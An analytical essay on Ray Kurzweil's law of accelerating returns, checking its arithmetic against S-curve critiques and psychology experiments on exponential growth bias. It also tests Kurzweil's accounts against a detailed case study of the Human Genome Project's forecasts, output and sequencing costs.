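# Accelerating returns in technology and the case against linear forecasts of scientific progress

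## The argument and its arithmetic

The American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil developed the law of accelerating returns around 2000. He argues that technology improves exponentially or faster because each generation of tools helps engineers build the next. Most people who forecast distant technologies, he says, assume that progress will continue at its recent pace. If the pace is rising, the dates they predict will be too late. Much of this argument is arithmetic that a reader can check before looking at any data.

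### The linear and the exponential view

Kurzweil (2001) named the two outlooks in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. People with the "intuitive linear" view expect the next fifty years to bring roughly as much change as fifty years at today's pace. People with the "historical exponential" view expect the pace itself to keep multiplying. Kurzweil argues that people take the linear view because recent years dominate their memory and because, over a few years, an exponential curve is very hard to tell from a straight line.

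Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, describes a form of linear forecasting among researchers that he calls "scientist's pessimism". Researchers absorbed in a current problem forget that they will have better tools for the next stage. His example is a Nobel laureate who said in a debate that self-replicating nanoscale machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that a hundred years was a fair estimate at the pace of progress at the time, but replied that the work would take 25 calendar years.

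The argument makes three claims, and each can fail without the others. The first, a historical claim, is that important measures of technology grow exponentially. The second, a psychological claim, is that people, including experts, extrapolate in straight lines. The third is the conclusion that forecast dates for distant technology are too late. It follows from the first two only if the growth lasts as long as the forecast runs and the quantity that grows is what was holding the technology back.

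Kurzweil himself gives an example from a 2003 conference, where James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil thought this was far too slow. Researchers had already produced the effect in mice by blocking a single gene, and he expected drugs for humans within five to ten years. Watson may well have been extrapolating in a straight line, but Kurzweil's faster forecast was still wrong, because no such drug existed ten years later.

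Kurzweil acknowledges that forecasts can also be too high. He writes that people overestimate short-term progress because they leave out necessary details, and that investors in the internet bubble of the late 1990s paid for growth well beyond what even an exponential trend could deliver.

### Growth, scales and ceilings

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period (100, 110, 120, 130), while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor (100, 110, 121, 133). For modest growth rates, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage, so a quantity growing 7 percent a year doubles about every ten years. For a falling cost, the equivalent is the halving time.

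If a quantity starts at 100 and doubles every ten years, it rises by about 7.2 in the first year. A linear forecast based on that year adds 7.2 for every later year.

| Years from start | Exponential | Straight line from the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107.2 | 107.2 |
| 2 | 114.9 | 114.4 |
| 5 | 141 | 136 |
| 10 | 200 | 172 |
| 50 | 3,200 | 459 |
| 100 | 102,400 | 818 |

After two years the gap is half a unit, small enough for almost any measurement error to hide. The gap starts small because the exponential function expands as 1 + x + x²/2 + ..., where x is the growth rate times the elapsed time. The first two terms form a straight line. After one year, x is 0.069 and the squared term adds only 0.0024. After a century, x is 6.9 and the first two terms make up very little of the total.

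On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced and an exponential becomes a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. This makes changes in the growth rate easier to spot, but it also makes it tempting to extend the line into the future. In *The Singularity Myth*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2006) complained that Kurzweil criticizes others for extending straight lines and then does the same on logarithmic paper.

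Modis's alternative is the S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. In its simplest form, the logistic, the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still remaining:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, plots a case with a ceiling of 100, a midpoint at time 50 and a steepness of 0.1. At time 20 the S-curve has reached 4.7 and the matching exponential 5.0. At time 31 they are at 13 and 15, and Modis takes this 15 percent gap as the point where nobody could still confuse the two. At the midpoint the exponential is double the S-curve, and by time 70 it has reached 739 while the S-curve is at 88. Early data therefore fit both curves, so the ceiling has to be estimated from other knowledge, such as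 a physical limit.

Kurzweil accepts that any particular method follows an S-curve. He claims that a new method takes over as the old one nears its limit, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and that the successive S-curves together produce continuing exponential growth. Modis answers that the whole series also follows an S-curve. Neither position follows from the mathematics, and people who estimate a ceiling early also make mistakes. Modis expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off, at least for some time, at 33 percent of the population, but well over half the world is now online.

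The experience curve, or Wright's law, relates unit cost to cumulative production, the number of units an industry has ever made, rather than to time. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by a fixed percentage. If the cut is 20 percent and a unit costs $100 when the industry has made 1,000 of them, it will cost $80 at 2,000, $64 at 4,000 and about $51 at 8,000. If cumulative production doubles every two years, the cost will also fall by 20 percent every two years. On a chart against time, this decline will look inevitable, but it would stop if production stopped.

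### The knee that moves

Kurzweil writes that technology is now reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. The apparent bend between the flat and steep parts of an exponential on an ordinary chart depends on the vertical scale. Modis drew one exponential four times with different vertical axes, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. Doubling the height of every point on an exponential gives the same curve shifted earlier by one doubling time. The curve grows by the same percentage everywhere, so no point on it differs in shape from any other.

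Extending the time axis to the present also moves the knee of the curve. The investor Steve Jurvetson, quoted on the blog amitp (2005), observed that anyone who plots the curve again five years later will find the knee five years further on. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly wrote that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the chart in 1800 and concluded that the explosion was about to happen.

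Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* sets out a reasonable defence of the knee. The curve has no special point, but the people watching it may have fixed standards, and something changes for them when the curve crosses those standards. Kurzweil gives the good example of the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years in the 1980s without the general public noticing. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same time, and the public noticed, though the number of nodes had quadrupled in both periods. A knee in this sense is the point where the curve crosses a threshold people care about, so anyone who uses the word should say which threshold they mean.

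### Why most of the gain comes late

If a cumulative total doubles every year, the last year supplies half of the final total and the last three years supply seven-eighths. Kurzweil likes the story of the inventor of chess, who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first half of the board holds about 4 billion grains and the whole board 18 million trillion. In his 2005 book he describes a lake where lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1 percent of the water, and seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, are enough to cover the whole lake before he returns.

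Suppose a project is 1 percent complete after seven years. At that rate, the remaining 99 percent would take another 693 years. If the completed share instead doubles every year, reaching 100 percent takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings, so the project finishes in about 6.6 more years. Kurzweil presents the history of the Human Genome Project as an example of this kind of growth.

The shorter forecast depends on the doublings continuing to the end. Suppose they stop after 3.3 years, when the project reaches 10 percent, and the team then continues at its most recent pace of five percentage points a year. The other 90 points take 18 years, for a total of about 21. That is far less than 693 years but more than three times the exponential forecast. At the 1 percent mark, nobody can tell from the record alone whether the doublings will continue or stop early.

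### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's best-known estimate applies the same reasoning to technology as a whole. He says the rate of progress doubles about every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), Long Now's summary of one of his talks, attributes 10,000 of those years of progress to the century's first nine decades and the rest to the final decade.

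If the rate of progress is 1 in the year 2000 and doubles every ten years, integrating it over T years gives an exact total of (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1), or about 14,800 years of progress for T = 100. Crediting each decade with its closing rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460, while using its opening rate gives 10,230. The closing-rate method reproduces several, but not all, of Kurzweil's figures.

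| Quantity | Kurzweil's figure | With closing rates | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in the 20th century, in years at the 2000 rate | 25 (2001), 20 (2005) | 20 | 14.4 |
| Progress in the 21st century | 20,000 | 20,460 | 14,800 |
| Calendar years for the next 100 years of progress | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| Calendar years for the next 20 years of progress | 14 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Calendar years for the 20 after that | 7 | 5 | 6.6 |

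The overstatement is about a third for the century and five calendar years for the "century of progress", but it does not refute the argument. Kurzweil says the rate of progress doubles "approximately" every decade, and a doubling time of 9.5 years brings the integral back above 20,000. He also holds that the acceleration is itself speeding up (a double exponential), which would raise the figure further. But nobody has measured the doubling time well, and if it is twenty years instead of ten, the century brings only about 900 years of progress, less than a sixteenth as much.

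The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, misreads the intervals of fourteen and seven years as the start of a series that keeps halving, and calls the result absurd. The series 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on adds up to 28 years, which would put unlimited progress before 2028. If the rate of progress instead doubles each decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The total time grows without limit as more blocks are added, so progress stays finite at every date.

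The claim is harder to defend when applied to the past. *How Much Progress?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, converts the 20,000 years into growth of 7 percent a year and points out that this rate implies humanity made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before. Kurzweil can reply that doublings took longer in earlier times, which gives older centuries a larger share. That is a fair reply, but it gives up the steady ten-year doubling as a description of history and leaves open what is being counted as progress.

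### What to ask of a curve

For any curve like this, we need to know what it measures, what drove the trend, and whether that measure is what we care about.

Kurzweil measures technology as a whole by the rate of "paradigm shifts", and his evidence is fifteen lists of milestones from the origin of life to the internet. Modis, who had compiled the data, says that the lists were not independent. He had supplied the dates for one, another consisted of his own guesses, and the fifteenth was an average of thirteen others. A passage quoted in a discussion at Econlib (2005) applies the doubling to productivity growth, which would rise from 3.5 percent a year in the decade to 2005 to 7 percent in the next decade and 14 percent in the one after. But in 2012 Modis found that a slowing S-curve fitted real US output better than an exponential did.

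A measure may improve because new ideas build on earlier ones, because production grows, or because spending rises. A trend that depends on rising budgets will last as long as the budgets rise. Kurzweil himself notes that the computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in revenue, and its research budgets grew accordingly.

Even a well-measured trend with a known cause may measure the wrong thing. Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain around 2023, but added in the same essay that such hardware is necessary, not sufficient, for human-level intelligence. His hardware date would also apply to intelligence only if the software were ready by then, which we cannot infer from the price of computation.

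## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people extrapolate growth, mostly in pollution, savings and epidemics rather than technology. They found that people underestimate the future value of something that grows exponentially, often by a very large factor. They call this error exponential growth bias.

### The pollution index

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran the best-known experiment in 1975. They showed people a pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five successive years, and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value five years later if nothing stopped the growth. The figures are rounded powers of e (about 2.718), so the index grows roughly 2.7-fold each year and would reach 22,026 after five more years. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 percent of participants gave less than half the correct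 answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

Two years later Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summed up the typical answers with a formula:

estimate = last figure × (α e^(βb))^5

Here b is the true growth exponent, which is 1 for this series. β is the share of that exponent that people take into account, and α is a general readiness to name large numbers. Both α and β are 1 for someone who extrapolates correctly. Most participants who saw numbers had a β of about 0.20, and most who saw a graph had one of about 0.04. Putting those values into the formula, with α between 1 and 1.1, gives the last two rows of this table.

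| Way of extrapolating 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | Index five years later |
|---|---|
| Constant growth factor (the correct answer) | 22,026 |
| Simplest polynomial through all five figures | 4,353 |
| Straight line, adding the last yearly rise of 93 | 613 |
| Typical answer from numbers | 400 to 650 |
| Typical answer from a graph | 180 to 290 |

The typical answer from numbers is close to the straight line, as Kurzweil would expect. The typical answer from a graph is lower still.

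Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers cite it more and more without reading it critically. The table shows one weakness, which is that more than one rule can produce the same five numbers. A participant who continued them with the polynomial would have followed a defensible rule and still been counted among the 90 percent. This does not explain the answers of the two-thirds who went below 2,203, and other researchers have since found the same bias with quite different materials.

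### More data, and falling series

In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers tested in 1978 whether more data helped 128 psychology students extrapolate exponential growth. All saw series covering the same range, but some saw three figures (3, 20, 148), some five and some seven. The students had 20 seconds for each problem and were to assume that the process went on "uninhibited".

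Showing people more figures from the same series made their answers worse. For the series from 3 to 148, the correct answer was about 8,100. In the model Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the responses, the typical answer was about 780 with three figures, 440 with five and 320 with seven. They suggest that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring figures, which shrink when more figures fill the same range. If this also applies to technology, a specialist who follows a field month by month may underestimate its growth more than an outsider who checks once a decade.

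The result also bore on a dispute about how people extrapolate. The psychologist Gregory Jones held that they continue the simplest polynomial that fits the figures. For this series, that would give 737 from three figures, 2,625 from five and 4,035 from seven. The first prediction matches people's answers, but with five and seven figures the predictions move in the opposite direction from the answers. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, nevertheless argued that a polynomial explained later data better. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, defended Wagenaar's view that people recognise the growth as exponential but use much too small a growth factor. Both sides accepted that people underestimate the growth, but they disagreed over whether "linear thinking" describes the cause.

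People make much smaller errors when the series is inverted so that it falls. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series and asked some of them for the value in 1980, five years after the last figure. One series fell from 25,000 to about 683 in four years and would have reached about 8 by 1980. By the fitted formula, the median student would have said about 24, which is wrong by a factor of three. The typical answer to the rising series was wrong by a factor of more than thirty. The best quarter of the students made no systematic error.

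Other students had to say when a falling series would reach a given level. The right answer was always 1980, and even weaker students (at the third quartile) answered 1980 or 1982. The same trend in technology can appear as rising performance or as falling cost, and a table of the price of a computation should mislead people less than a table of computations per dollar.

Graphs gave a smaller improvement. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students pairs of curves, one speeding up and one slowing down, that would both reach the edge of the chart at the same moment. In 67 percent of the judgements, the students expected the slowing curve to arrive first. Most of the slowing curve's movement is in the visible part, while the other curve's steep part is still to come.

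### Training, incentives and household money

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found with 521 participants that knowing more mathematics reduces the bias in judging exponential growth but does not remove it. The bias also persists when researchers pay people for correct answers.

Of these experiments, a 2009 study by Christandl and Fetchenhauer of how laypeople and experts judge economic growth comes closest to expert forecasting. A post at Econlib (2009) gives the main figures. The correct answer was a rise of 238.64 percent, the result of 5 percent annual growth over 25 years. Adding 5 percent 25 times gives only 125 percent. About nine in ten participants guessed too low, and only 10 to 15 percent gave an answer between half and double the correct figure. Experts underestimated less than laypeople.

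Economists wanted to know whether the error costs people money. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years. With a single deposit of $10,000 at 7 percent annual interest, a person making this error would expect to have $38,000 after 40 years, but the account would hold about $150,000.

Stango and Zinman (2009) used a US survey of household finances that asked people how much they would repay in total if they bought $1,000 of goods in twelve monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Many people would call a total of $1,200 20 percent interest, but the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month, so the true yearly rate is about 35 percent. Almost everyone surveyed guessed too low a rate. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even when compared with households with similar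 characteristics. The question measures people's grasp of exponential growth only indirectly, since a person could also get it wrong by forgetting that the debt shrinks each month.

Levy and Tasoff (2016) measured the bias more directly by asking a representative sample of Americans paid questions about compound growth. They estimated that about a third of people ignored compounding altogether, and found that people with a stronger bias had accumulated fewer assets. Something else, such as a general lack of interest in money, could contribute to both sides of this correlation. But the bias could plausibly reduce assets itself, because someone who underestimates how fast debts grow will borrow too much and then have to cut back when the balance turns out larger than expected.

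People also have a poor sense of their own error. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, offered participants help with the arithmetic at a price. The amount people would pay had hardly any relation to how much the help would improve their answers. A forecaster who misjudges exponential growth may therefore see no reason to check the forecast.

### The pandemic experiments

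In March 2020, the early spread of COVID-19 gave researchers a real exponential process that the public was following. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of that month, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*.

Participants first stated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. On average, they put the first three days too high and the last two too low, so the curve they described was nearly straight, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7 percent. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. The error was far smaller than in the pollution experiment, but the task was also much easier, because participants had to recall less than a week of figures from the news and did not have to extrapolate.

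In a second study, half of the participants read a short warning that US cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget the spread speeds up. Their estimates curved more than those of the other participants, though still too little, and they were more willing to support social distancing.

In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time of three days, and then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them first had to write down estimates for days 3, 6, 9 and 12, and their final estimates were 173 percent higher than those of people who estimated only day 15. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment, by contrast, working year by year had not helped participants, who applied the same low growth factor at every step. This is probably because they had to work out the growth factor themselves, whereas Lammers and colleagues gave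 people the doubling time and spaced the steps to match it, so each step only required doubling the last number.

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes a related experiment that also found less bias when people saw doubling times instead of growth rates. Participants also estimated how many infections a slower rate of spread would prevent, and most underestimated this benefit. Among those who saw growth rates, 66 percent gave a number smaller than the difference between their own estimates for the fast and slow epidemics, compared with 76 percent of those who saw doubling times.

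This second error complicates Kurzweil's side of the argument, because people who underrate exponential growth also underrate how much a slowdown changes the result. Someone who has learned to expect a doubling every ten years may still underestimate how much less growth a century brings if the doubling time is really twenty.

### Whether logarithmic charts help

An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which makes it easier to extrapolate. Ciccione and colleagues found that people extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias, and that a logarithmic scale reduced their errors with exponential ones. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found a similar benefit in a pandemic experiment in which 122 participants each judged 20 charts. Their underestimates were largest on ordinary scales and when the chart showed a later stage of the epidemic, while their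 predictions from logarithmic charts were close to the correct value.

*Is my visualization better than yours?* reports less encouraging results. Participants read ordinary charts well, with about 90 percent correct on the first three questions, but around 40 percent went wrong when comparing two curves and predicting their growth. Logarithmic charts helped with that prediction, but people made mistakes reading them because they treated the small marks between the labelled values as evenly spaced. When asked to put a number on future growth, they guessed too low from the ordinary chart and too high from the logarithmic one.

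These results are compatible. A logarithmic scale helps people see that a trend is continuing and in which direction, but it makes them worse at converting a position on the chart back into a quantity. For technology forecasts, the safest method is probably to extend the line on a logarithmic chart and then calculate the value instead of reading it off. The choice of scale does not determine whether extending the line is justified.

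### From bare series to technology forecasts

The experiments support Kurzweil's psychological claim for ordinary people who make quick, intuitive judgements about a bare series of numbers. Kurzweil extends the claim much further, to scientists who forecast their own fields. None of these experiments asked engineers or scientists to forecast a technology they worked on, and there are several reasons why their errors might differ in size.

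The pollution index grew extremely fast, doubling about every eight months. The five-year forecast therefore covered more than seven doublings, and a straight line fell short by a factor of 36. For a technology that doubles every two years, a straight line from the latest year's gain falls short by a factor of only 2.3 over five years, which a forecaster's margin for uncertainty might well cover. Over twenty years, it falls short by a factor of about 150. If experts do think linearly, their short-term forecasts should be only modestly low and their long-term ones far too low.

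Experts also have time and tools. The students in the early experiments had 20 or 30 seconds for each problem, and the 1977 instructions ruled out formal mathematics. An engineer who fits a growth rate to cost figures in a spreadsheet does not need to judge the compounding by intuition. The bias can distort offhand remarks, such as the Nobel laureate's hundred-year estimate in Kurzweil's example, more than worked forecasts, and much of what experts say about distant technology is closer to an offhand remark.

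The most important difference is that the experimenters told participants to assume the growth would continue, which makes 22,026 the correct answer. A real forecaster has to decide whether to assume this, using what they know about costs, physical limits and competitors' plans. In the pandemic, for example, participants in the third study by Lammers and colleagues who doubled the case count every three days for 15 days would have predicted a 32-fold rise. Confirmed US cases rose a little more than threefold, from about 200,000 at the end of March to roughly 650,000 in the middle of April, as people stayed at home and the spread slowed, so someone with a strong exponential growth bias could have made a better forecast than someone who calculated the doubling correctly.

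A forecast that turns out too low is weak evidence of linear thinking, because the forecaster may instead have expected a subsidy to end or a technical problem to persist. Energy agencies repeatedly expected too little solar power, and AI researchers have misjudged their own field in both directions. To separate the possible causes, a researcher would have to ask the same experts what growth rate and what final level they expect, then check whether the two answers agree. An expert who expects a doubling every two years for twenty years but only a tenfold improvement has underestimated exponential growth, as people do in the laboratory experiments. If the expert instead expects the doublings to stop after six years, that is a claim about the technology and can only be tested with evidence about the technology.

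## The Human Genome Project, 1990 to 2003

The Human Genome Project was an international, publicly funded effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, which is about 3 billion chemical units (bases) long. It began in 1990, and its leaders declared it complete in April 2003. Kurzweil often uses it to show how badly linear forecasts can fail. It makes a good test because its scientists published targets every few years, so we can compare what they planned with what happened.

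### Kurzweil's versions of the story

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that critics at the start of the project had pointed out that, at the speed then possible, it would take thousands of years. In his 2005 book, he instead described biochemists who had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the genome and expected the whole to take a century or longer. Kurzweil (2006) wrote that the sceptics were "still going strong" ten years later, when the project was 2 percent complete. O'Keefe (2007), in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, quotes him as saying it was 1 percent complete after seven years. Later that year, Kurzweil (2007) wrote that it had reached 1 percent after seven and a half years.

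| Version | Progress at the start | What sceptics said then | Progress later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | No figure | Thousands of years | No figure |
| 2005 | One ten-thousandth sequenced in a year | A century, if not longer | No figure |
| 2006 | One ten-thousandth collected in total | A hundred years at least | 2% after ten years |
| May 2007 | No figure | No forecast | 1% after seven years |
| Late 2007 | One ten-thousandth collected by 1989 | Doubted that 15 years was possible | 1% after seven and a half years |

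The 2001 and 2005 versions describe different mistakes. At a constant rate of one ten-thousandth of the genome a year, sequencing would take 10,000 years, which fits the critics' view in the 2001 version. The biochemists in the 2005 version expected it to take about a century "even with reasonable anticipated advances", so they must have assumed an average pace a hundred times faster than their own. With steady percentage growth, that means the pace would rise about 6.7 percent a year, doubling roughly every eleven years. They expected acceleration but greatly underestimated it, which is close to what Wagenaar thought his participants did with the pollution index.

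Kurzweil does not name the sceptics in any of these versions, so readers cannot check what they said or what they assumed about future tools. The project's own plans are better evidence of what specialists expected.

### What the planners assumed in 1990

The US National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy ran the American part of the project. Their first five-year plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), puts the amount of human DNA sequenced by then at slightly more than 5 million bases, in many short stretches. That is about 0.17 percent of the genome, or seventeen times the one ten-thousandth that Kurzweil gives as the total in his 2006 and late 2007 versions. His figure is more plausible as a yearly output. Biologists had had practical sequencing methods for about fifteen years, so they had averaged a third of a million bases a year, or roughly one ten-thousandth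 of the genome.

In 1990, the largest published genome was that of a virus, at 170,000 bases. In the most advanced laboratories, one person with one machine could finish about 2,000 bases a day. At that rate, the 3 billion bases of the human genome would take one person 1.5 million working days, or some 6,000 years. "Thousands of years" is therefore a reasonable estimate for a single worker, but it leaves out the possibility of hiring more people and building better machines.

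The planners focused mainly on cost. Laboratories that sequenced DNA routinely paid $2 to $5 for each finished base, including salaries and overheads, so the whole genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion. The planned budget was about $200 million a year for fifteen years, or $3 billion, and it also had to pay for maps, databases, training and work on other species. The planners concluded that the cost had to fall below 50 cents a base, or $1.5 billion for the genome. They made this the target for the first five years and ruled out anything larger than pilot projects until they met it.

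If the cost fell from between $2 and $5 to 50 cents in five years, it would halve every one and a half to two and a half years. The planners also aimed to sequence only 10 million bases of human DNA in those five years, a third of one percent of the genome. At that constant rate, the whole genome would take 1,500 years, yet they proposed to finish in about fifteen. The planners were therefore counting on a large acceleration, whatever the unnamed biochemists thought.

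The project's planners treated a lower cost of sequencing as a condition for going ahead, and they did not assume that the cost would fall by itself. They thought it "by no means certain" that improving the existing methods would cut the cost enough, so they also paid for research into entirely new ones. They intended to review the cost after five years and then decide what to do next.

The planners underestimated how much could be mapped and sequenced, but they expected sequencing costs to fall sooner than they did. In October 1998, three years after the target date, the large centres still paid about 50 cents a base on average. Mapping went much faster than planned. According to the Department of Energy's *Research Goals*, the agencies revised the first plan in 1993 because of unexpected progress. By September 1994 researchers had a genetic map with 3,000 markers, against a goal of 600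 to 1,500. Sequencing also exceeded its target. In 1993 the agencies aimed for 80 million bases from all species by 1998, and the total reached 291 million.

### The share completed

The next table shows how much of the human sequence was finished, meaning that it had no more than one error in 10,000 bases and that its gaps were closed as far as the methods allowed. The figures for March 1999 come from the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*. The shares are based on a rounded total of 3 billion bases.

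| Date | Finished bases | Share of genome | Cost per finished base |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1990 | 5 million | 0.2% | $2 to $5 |
| October 1998 | 180 million | 6% | About $0.50 |
| March 1999 | 260 million | 9% | $0.20 to $0.30 |
| October 2000 | 835 million | 28% | No figure |
| February 2001 | About 1 billion | 33% | No figure |
| April 2003 | 99% of the gene-containing part | Declared complete | Under $0.09 (November 2002) |

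Kurzweil's figure of 2 percent after ten years is clearly wrong. In October 2000, ten years after the project started, the centres had finished 28 percent of the sequence and had a rough version of more than 90 percent. When he called the project "completed" in early 2001, about a third of the sequence was in final form.

The story that 1 percent of the genome had been sequenced after seven years, in October 1997, is closer to the truth. By October 1998 the centres had sequenced a total of 180 million bases and had the capacity to sequence 90 million a year. If they had worked at that capacity for the whole preceding year, they would have started it with 90 million bases, or 3 percent of the genome. This estimate is rough, because actual output may have differed from capacity. But if the share had been 1 percent in October 1997, the total would have had to grow sixfold in twelve months. The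 share was probably a few percent, which is still small enough to support Kurzweil's main point that most of the sequence came late.

His figures also make the growth look smoother than it was. In the late 2007 version, the share grows from 0.01 percent to 1 percent in about seven and a half years and then doubles seven more times, close to one doubling a year throughout. In the official record, the finished total doubled about every 1.6 years during preparation, from April 1990 to October 1998, and about every 1.1 years during production, from then to the end.

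The costs show a similar difference. In the chart Kurzweil presented in 2006, the price of sequencing a base falls from $10 in 1990 to 2 cents in 2004, halving about every 19 months. From the planners' $2 to $5 in 1990 to under 9 cents in November 2002, the cost halved every 26 to 34 months. Part of the gap may come from the starting point, because laboratories that did only occasional sequencing paid much more than $5 a base.

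### Forecasting the finish from 1998

The agencies adopted their last five-year plan in October 1998, when the project had 6 percent of the sequence. They promised the full sequence by the end of 2003, two years earlier than their previous forecast, and a rough version covering at least 90 percent of it by the end of 2001. A forecaster then could have used the same record to predict very different completion dates.

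| Method | Finish date |
|---|---|
| Straight line at the existing capacity of 90 million bases a year | Early 2030 |
| Doubling every 1.6 years, the average since 1990 | Mid-2005 |
| The agencies' plan | End of 2003 |
| Doubling every year | Late 2002 |
| What happened | April 2003 |

The linear forecast gives 31 years for sequencing the roughly 2,820 million remaining bases, but the work took four and a half years. Both exponential forecasts are far more accurate, and the slower one predicts completion in 2005, the original deadline. This strongly supports Kurzweil's claim that linear forecasts can mislead. However, the two exponential forecasts differ by more than two and a half years because one uses a doubling time of one year and the other uses 1.6 years. An outsider in 1998 would have had no obvious reason to choose the shorter doubling time over the longer one.

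A linear forecaster who repeated the calculation would soon have noticed the error. Between October 1998 and March 1999, the finished total rose by 80 million bases. At that pace the remaining work would take 14 years, less than half the earlier estimate. By the last quarter of 2000 the centres were finishing 1 billion bases a year, and a linear forecast from that point puts completion in December 2002, four months too early. A forecast that doubles the October 2000 total every year gives August 2002, eight months too early.

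The straight-line forecast did well at the end because the rate of finishing had stopped growing. The centres added roughly 2 billion finished bases in the last two and a half years, an average of 800 million a year, slightly below the rate they had already reached. The final doublings, which are central to Kurzweil's account, therefore came from finishing bases at a fairly steady rate.

The agencies' 1998 targets also turned out to be too modest. They aimed for a capacity of at least 500 million bases a year by 2003, at no more than 25 cents a base. By November 2002, according to the Department of Energy, the centres could sequence more than 1,400 million bases a year at under 9 cents each, beating both targets by a factor of almost three.

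Their finish date was more ambitious than their capacity target. To sequence the remaining 2,820 million bases by the end of 2003, the centres would have needed to average about 540 million a year, which is more than the minimum capacity planned for the final year. The people who set these numbers may have expected more than they promised. An agency that depends on yearly funding has good reason to choose targets it can beat, so low targets are only weak evidence that its scientists think linearly.

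### What raised the pace

Part of the late surge was scheduled from the start, because the planners put maps and simpler organisms first and left most of the human sequence for later. Maps of known landmarks along the chromosomes let teams divide the DNA among themselves and put the pieces back in order. The centres could test their methods on the much smaller genomes of bacteria, yeast and a small roundworm. They finished sequencing yeast in 1996 and the bacterium *E. coli* in 1997. In 1995 the project's scientists considered producing a rough human sequence early, but decided that the methods were still changing too fast. Full-scale human sequencing began only in March 1999.

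Francis Collins, who directed the National Human Genome Research Institute, credited this order of work in *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (2001), describing the maps, better technology and model organisms as "critical stepping stones" to large-scale sequencing. By his account, a low share at the halfway mark was roughly what the planners had intended. A critic who extended the 1997 share in a straight line would have mistaken the pace of preparation for the pace of sequencing.

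The preparation also supports the law of accelerating returns, since the project used its early years to build tools for the later ones. But the planners chose when to switch from building tools to producing sequence. If they had planned more human sequencing and less mapping in 1992, the project could have sequenced a larger share of the genome by the halfway mark and still finished later.

Once production began, cheaper sequencing and higher spending both contributed to the growth in capacity. Running at full capacity would have cost about $45 million a year in October 1998 (90 million bases at 50 cents) and about $126 million in November 2002 (1,400 million bases at 9 cents). Capacity rose about 15.6-fold, the product of a 5.6-fold fall in unit cost and a 2.8-fold rise in spending. On a logarithmic scale, lower cost accounts for a little over three-fifths of the growth and higher spending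 for the rest. The split is approximate because the later capacity and cost are limits rather than exact values.

Much of the fall in cost came from better machines and software. Sequencing machines sort DNA fragments by length as the fragments move through a gel. Older machines used flat slabs of gel, while newer ones used thin capillaries, which were easier to automate. Robots took over more of the sample preparation. New software estimated the chance that the machine had misread each base, so other programs could join overlapping fragments with less human checking. The most automated centres could process more than 100,000 reactions in twelve hours.

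Individual jumps in output also depended on purchases. Many centres bought a new generation of machines at about the same time and began installing them in June 1999. Within eight months, the centres' output rose about eightfold, to nearly 7 million samples a month. These three doublings came far faster than any trend in the earlier record would have predicted, and growth could not have continued at that rate without another round of purchases.

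The money for this expansion came from several countries. In March 1999 the National Human Genome Research Institute announced $81.6 million in new grants for three American groups. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, made about $77 million available to the Sanger Centre near Cambridge for the next twelve months. Twenty groups in six countries eventually contributed to the rough sequence.

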